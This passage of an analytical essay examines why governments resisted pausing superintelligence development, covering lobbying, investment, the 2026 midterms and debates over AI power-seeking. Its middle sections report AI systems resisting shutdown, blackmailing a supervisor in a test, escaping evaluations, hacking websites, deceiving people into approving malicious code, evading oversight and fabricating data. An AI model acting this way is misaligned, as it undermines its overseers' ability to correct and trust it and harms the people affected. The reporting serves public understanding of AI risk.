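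Warnings about superintelligence may also give governments a reason to build it. A minister who accepts that a technology could give its owner control of the world may decide that it is too dangerous to build, or that a friendly country must build it first. Altman reasoned in the second way in 2015, when he told Musk that someone other than Google should get there first, and a defence ministry has even more reason to do so.

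Rivals can still reach agreements. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and a ban on biological weapons in 1972. The ban is a mixed example, because President Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons, partly because he thought they had little military value, and the Soviet Union went on to break the ban in secret on a huge scale. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything they wanted. A halt to AI development would mean giving up the most valuable technology either country has, and no existing treaty is a close precedent for that.

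### The case for building quickly

People who favour rapid deployment usually see delay, not deployment, as the gamble with humanity's future. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) set a statement by MIRI beside the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) of Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing AI down "will cost lives".

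About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 10,000 preventable deaths. The same reasoning applies when a drug that AI helps discover arrives a year late. Proponents of rapid deployment think regulators ignore these victims because nobody can identify the people a missing technology would have saved.

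Proponents also distrust the people who ask for rules. Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. Small firms cannot afford the lawyers they would need to comply. Obernolte, who wants some federal requirements, said that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

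Governments had their own reasons to favour rapid deployment. In January 2025 the British government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, and suggested that full adoption could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. This was very attractive to a country with slow growth and strained public services. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2022 study which found that strategy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. If ministers believe AI will spread anyway, they will focus on who benefits from it rather than on whether to slow it down.

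By 2026 a lot of people were using AI, although much of the promised growth had yet to arrive:

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% | Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) |
| US employees who use it at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) |
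| US employees who use it daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37%, no higher than before | McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) |

The argument from growth is a strong reason to let people use existing AI, but a weaker reason to build superintelligence. MIRI's draft agreement would exempt driverless cars and let people keep current models, so it would not cause the road deaths in the example. Proponents of the growth argument would answer that the largest benefits, such as cures for cancer, may need much more capable systems.

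It also leaves out the size of the risk. If a year's delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million of today's eight billion people on average. Someone who accepts that figure will want the delay, even if it means much less growth. Andreessen thinks the figure is close to zero. The two sides disagree far more about this figure than about the value of growth, and few ministers wanted to settle the disagreement themselves.

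### Investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That was nearly 58,000 times the roughly $7.1 million MIRI spent that year.

This comparison is weak evidence about political influence. The $410 billion went on buildings, chips and power equipment, some of it for ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, and none of it was meant to influence politicians. MIRI was also only a small part of the movement, and a good argument doesn't need that much money behind it. Nor does the gap show that MIRI would have won with more money.

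Investment mattered in a less direct way, by giving governments something to lose. Jason Furman, who had worried in 2016 that America had too little AI, calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the country's economic growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries fill some of the gap. Even so, a president who forced a pause would have risked a recession and a fall in the stock market. The 2022 study of national strategies described a similar trap, in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to come true.

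Investment probably did more to keep the policy in place than to start it, since the sums were smaller when Trump changed course in January 2025 and Biden's officials had faced the same kind of pressure. Investment also created opponents, because data centres bring noise, a demand for water and perhaps higher electricity bills to people who may see none of the profits. Many of those people came to vote against them.

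### Lobbying and campaign money

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* gives these figures for lobbying in the third quarter of 2025:

| Company | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million |
| OpenAI | $920,000 |

Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Together the four spent $9.6 million in three months, more than MIRI spent in total that year. Lobbying spending is a fairer comparison than capital spending, because lobbyists and MIRI's staff both try to change officials' minds. MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026.

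Companies also had access that money alone does not explain. Trump put the venture capitalist David Sacks in charge of AI policy, and technology companies gave to his inauguration and to the new White House ballroom. Haven (2026) argues in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* that both parties have long given in to the industry's money and to its threats that rules will weaken the economy and national security. The AI Now Institute also complains that companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" without meaning it.

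In August 2025 some of the industry's leaders set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors were Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Transformer reported that the network had raised more than $50 million by early March 2026. A group like this can influence a legislator who thinks it might spend money in their district, even if it never does.

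But groups that wanted stricter rules spent more on the campaign. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by these groups up to 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's network and its allies. Anthropic gave $40 million to one of the groups, Public First Action, so this was partly a fight between AI companies. Reports of far larger sums usually include spending by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' total at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto.

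The spending achieved little. By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. The groups on the other side backed several winners, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is now going to Congress. Two populist groups set out to defeat a total of ten candidates, and all ten lost. But most of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and most of Public First's Republican candidates lost too, so Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing between the parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the industry's groups had changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties.

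Lobbying helps to explain why California and New York weakened their bills, but it explains the federal change less well. Leading the Future did not exist when Trump revoked Biden's order, and a few weeks before the group launched, the Senate voted almost unanimously against a moratorium that much of the industry wanted. Vance and Sacks also seem to have sincerely believed what they said about regulation.

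### Slow laws and the Collingridge dilemma

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, so Trump could end the main federal duty with a signature. Chuck Schumer had held nine forums on AI in 2023 and published a policy framework in May 2024. In November 2024, after the Republicans won the Senate, Transformer reported that the framework was "dead". The next Congress was not much faster. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House.

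Companies can release new models while legislators are still arguing, so in practice doing nothing is a decision in favour of deployment. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, for example, and some of the Act's duties will start more than seven years later. Slowness can also favour restraint, since it has stopped Congress from overriding state laws.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to control early on, but nobody knows enough then about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

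Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923, when a ban would have inconvenienced a few companies. By the time doctors had good evidence that ordinary exposure was damaging children's brains, refineries and car engines all over the world depended on it. The United States did not finish removing lead from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996.

AI fits the pattern fairly well. In 2016, when the White House decided that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, there was not much industry to protect or evidence to act on. In 2026, AI agents have escaped their developers' control, and investment in the industry is among the largest in history.

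Many officials reacted to the uncertainty by asking for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Newsom said in his veto of SB 1047 that AI rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing rules until researchers knew how much risk AI added beyond that of ordinary computers.

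The demand for strong evidence before regulating AI sounds reasonable, and some of the people who make it have no stake in the industry. Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of proof makes the proof harder to get, because companies hold most of the evidence. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. A run of good results can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Casper and colleagues also quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", which is very close to the language of the AI debate.

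They conclude that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, such as duties to report incidents and let outsiders examine models. California, New York and the EU have all started to do this. This argument supports gathering more evidence but does not justify a halt, because a government could gather that evidence and decide that the danger was small.

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can reverse easily. He called this quality corrigibility, 35 years before MIRI's paper used the word for machines. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes a similar approach called "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions and legal powers to act if they have to. MIRI's "off switch" follows the same logic, although a government would have to pay for a power it hopes never to use.

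Early control is more feasible than the dilemma can make it sound. American scientists and officials restricted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s without proof of harm, and many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human. Few businesses stood to lose much in either case. AI differed from these cases more in how many people already expected to profit from it than in how uncertain it was.

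### Voters and the 2026 midterms

Most Americans did not put speed ahead of safety. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. About one in ten preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that policy, so its figure warrants more caution than Gallup's.

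Politicians could ignore these opinions while few people voted on them, since people can want a rule and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. This had begun to change by November 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision. But voters could also say the same about inflation, and the question combined AI with data centres. Local votes on data centres are better evidence because voters were deciding a single issue. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states.

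The Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale counted 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. It listed lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as issues that candidates of both parties had campaigned on, but it did not list extinction.

Analysts disagree about how much AI influenced the election result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim still expects the election to change AI policy, and predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a law tougher than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

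Such a law would be the first to reach the fifth level of policy uptake, because officials could refuse approval. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 55 seats the Democrats would have to win over five Republicans. Trump would also have to sign it, a few months after backing self-regulation. Hashim guesses that he might, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him towards the industry.

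The new majority may also care more about other issues. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for legislation on both AI systems and data centres. Legislators could slow the industry through a moratorium on data centres without mentioning superintelligence. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to build in the United States. Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress for such standards. Haven, who wants strict rules, expects the industry to use its vast resources to win the Democrats back.

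Companies are already preparing for hearings and subpoenas. WilmerHale advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any promises match what they tell Congress and regulators. If companies take that advice, closer oversight could make them slower to promise restraint, at least until a law requires it.

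## Were the arguments, the evidence or the messengers at fault?

Some people resisted restraint because they doubted the case for it. An official with no stake in the AI industry and no fear of China could still think the argument for extinction risk was weak, the evidence was thin or the people presenting it were unreliable.

### Would an AI seek that much power?

The early organisations relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad, the philosopher who thinks political concern has outrun the argument, separates three claims that people often merge:

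1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Only the third claim makes AI an existential risk, and it does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might weigh them in a similar way. A slightly wrong goal, such as caring a little too much about green tea, would not be enough to make AI an existential risk either. The AI would have to care far too little about what happened to people, or want something else so badly that it outweighed their welfare.

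Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad put the plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and replied that the goal was to save lives. The reply is weak evidence about superintelligence, since an unsafe AI imitating benevolence would give the same answer.

Other researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues relies on the fact that shutting down closes off options. For example, an AI might be able to shut down, or to keep running and end up in one of nine other states. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to keep running.

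Thorstad objects that training does not produce values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit against her do not make him more likely to want to harm her. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most AIs would then choose Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

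The best answer is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), though it responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad. The paper models an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and it treats the agent's goals as random because nobody knows what they will be. Under several definitions, power is useful for most such goals. However, an observer who knows nothing about the goals often cannot tell which option offers more power, so the result often predicts nothing. The result is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

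Tarsney uses random goals only to represent ignorance about an AI's goals, so Thorstad's point about training does not refute him. If agents seek power by default, developers cannot be very sure before release that training has removed the tendency. But Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. The remaining dispute is over how reliably training shapes an AI's goals, which cannot be settled by theorems about imaginary agents. Thorstad has not shown that AI is safe, either. MIRI's governance team thought a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and an argument that falls well short of proof can still leave a chance that large.

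### What experiments and incidents have shown

When Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom wrote their early papers, no AI was capable enough to test their claims on, so they relied on theory. By 2025 researchers could run experiments. In one, they gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

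In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes. In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of the 13 models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

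Thorstad gives four reasons for caution. The models could not cause any serious harm in the experiment, it was a single study of a single task, and the strongest resistance came from one model. The fourth is that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These are good reasons not to read the study as a forecast of extinction, but they are less reassuring to an engineer, who would want an off-switch to work even when the request is badly worded.

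In 2026 agents also misbehaved outside the laboratory. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes from tests on a single day in August (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent had broken into a real website. Another had invented identities to plant malicious software and, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, tried to persuade real people to approve the code. In the British evaluation, agents running on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

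In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case, which OpenAI called a "misalignment". Later that month, the company disclosed six more under a new reporting framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In others, agents invented data, tried to evade oversight or uploaded files without the user's consent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception*.

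These incidents weaken the objection that models misbehave only when researchers invent a story to provoke them. Several began in safety tests, but they affected real websites and people. They do not show an AI trying to gain lasting power over humanity. Companies do not publish how many tasks their agents complete without trouble, so outsiders cannot calculate how common such behaviour is.

More incidents may not end the argument, because the two sides already agree on most of the current facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. Most of these disagreements were about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun,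 for example, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology.

### How good were the early predictions?

| Early prediction | Position in December 2026 |
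|---|---|
| Systems will exploit badly chosen measures of success | Held, in many experiments |
| An AI with a harmless goal may resist being turned off | Held for some models in some tests |
| An unsafe AI may imitate good behaviour | Held in experiments |
| A confined AI may manipulate people to get past safeguards | Held in a weak form, in the August 2026 incident |
| A small group will write a "seed" AI that improves itself | Failed so far: large companies train neural networks on vast amounts of computation |
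| AI needs new insights more than faster computers | Mostly failed |
| A machine will carry out instructions with disastrous literalness | Mostly failed: language models usually work out what people mean |
| AI may go from human level to superintelligence in days | Nobody can test it yet |
| A misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone | Nobody can test it safely |

It is debatable whether the argument about AI taking instructions literally has failed. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they had given it. A chatbot's good grasp of instructions does not refute this, though it makes it easier to explain a goal to a machine.

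Critics cite the failures to question MIRI's judgement about predictions that nobody can test. In a comment on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, one reader complained that the institute had made no major confirmed prediction in 20 years. The reader argued that anyone confident of doom should be able to predict something distinctive about the years before it.

Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A second reader agreed, saying that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third replied that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, which people can check along the way. Someone else brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who was right that people could fly, since birds did, although his designs were wrong. That example supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, but gives much less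 support to the claim that it would kill everyone, because that depends on how people build it.

### Can waiting for evidence be a mistake?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a catastrophe from AGI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. They therefore think governments should not act on such estimates.

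Casper and colleagues reply that demands for more evidence have often delayed rules that were already overdue. They cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where companies promoted biased research and then insisted that the science was unsettled. They also point out that an article by 17 researchers, which called for a high standard of evidence in AI policy, did not list the industry ties of five of them.

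According to Collins, OpenAI delayed some of the evidence by keeping quiet for weeks about an agent's hijacking of a German wiki forum. During those weeks, a legislator who wanted proof of misaligned behaviour would not have known about one of the clearest examples. The comparison with tobacco has limits, though, because people have also feared technologies that proved fairly harmless, and history alone cannot show whether AI is one of them.

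### Did warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers in AI ethics wanted governments to regulate AI but thought the talk of extinction was a diversion. The 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. They responded that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. That June, the journal *Nature* told readers in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial as a leading example of this criticism.

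Some critics of AI safety research make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument: money, talent and attention are limited, so if people spend them on a speculative danger, the victims of biased software have to wait. Some safety researchers complain in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on. Few people connect the two groups. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

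In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

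Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how serious it would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12† |
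| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36† | +0.07† |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42† | +0.11† |

The results marked † were not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no effect were real.

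The fall of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it was not quite statistically significant and did not appear again in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions shortly after people read the headlines, and the distraction argument is also about how donors spend money and legislators spend time. The EU's AI Act has rules on both biased hiring software and loss of control, so legislators can deal with both, although the EU has postponed the hiring rules.

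### A closed circle

Critics also distrusted the way AI safety researchers worked. Shazeda Ahmed's study described a close community that spread its ideas through its own forums, and Transformer reports that many of its members in the San Francisco area live with and date one another. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

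The pace of AI research is a reasonable excuse for skipping peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

Researchers who expect to find a dangerous AI may be too quick to see one. Some scientists have compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when people who hoped apes could use language read too much into the apes' behaviour.

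Independent checks would help, and they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, in which nine discussed their limitations properly but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. One person rated all the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The study also did not compare them with ordinary machine-learning papers, which may do no better. The British findings of August 2026 carry more weight than most partly because they came from a government body outside this circle.

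### FTX and the OpenAI board

The movement's reliance on a few donors hurt it in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Earlier that year, a political group he funded had spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSET, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost. After the collapse, the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned, and many promised grants went unpaid. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to repay about $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

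Critics thought effective altruism shared some of the blame. Bankman-Fried had defended enormous gambles by calculating their expected value, and effective altruists used similar calculations to argue for work on unlikely catastrophes. But a donor's crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. They also did not shut the movement out of government, since President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit both came within a year of FTX's collapse.

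The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 raised doubts about the competence of people who worried about AI. Two of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman, Helen Toner of CSET and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The board gave staff almost no explanation, and it looked to many people as though a faction obsessed with doomsday had nearly destroyed a successful company.

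The evidence for that interpretation is poor. Emmett Shear, whom the board briefly put in charge, said that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The directors handled the dismissal badly, but their defeat weakened the case for letting companies govern themselves. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said the episode showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. Legislators agreed on binding rules less than three weeks after Altman's return.

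### Did the warnings serve the companies?

According to an opinion piece in Flux, one reason AI developers warn about their own technology is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm their products already do. In 2023, Andrew Ng claimed that large companies were stoking fears of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. The warnings may also have worked as advertising, because they made the technology sound powerful and therefore worth investing in.

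This criticism fits the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction better than it fits MIRI, which wants to stop those executives' most important work. OpenAI and Google also showed, when they opposed SB 1047, that a company can gain from general talk of danger and still fight a specific rule.

### Did MIRI's bluntness work?

People told MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it decided not to be. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable, rather than shift it. It gave three reasons. Plenty of other organisations were already taking the moderate approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. Audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. And MIRI thought governments would never take a step as large as a worldwide shutdown unless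 they understood the full danger.

A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 suggests that this message is a poor way to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

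Trippenbach and colleagues, who accept that AI could cause extinction, suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience. They also think the title of a book by MIRI's leaders, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", might put people on the defensive, but they did not test it against a milder phrase.

Their method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Together, the studies suggest that a blunt warning can convince some people that the danger exists, but messages about jobs and children are more likely to get them to contact a politician.

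Neither study tested policymakers and their staff, who were MIRI's main audience. The British campaign for a ban on superintelligence offers some evidence about them. ControlAI, which led the campaign, was nearly as blunt as MIRI. More than 70 MPs and peers supported its bill, but the government did not.
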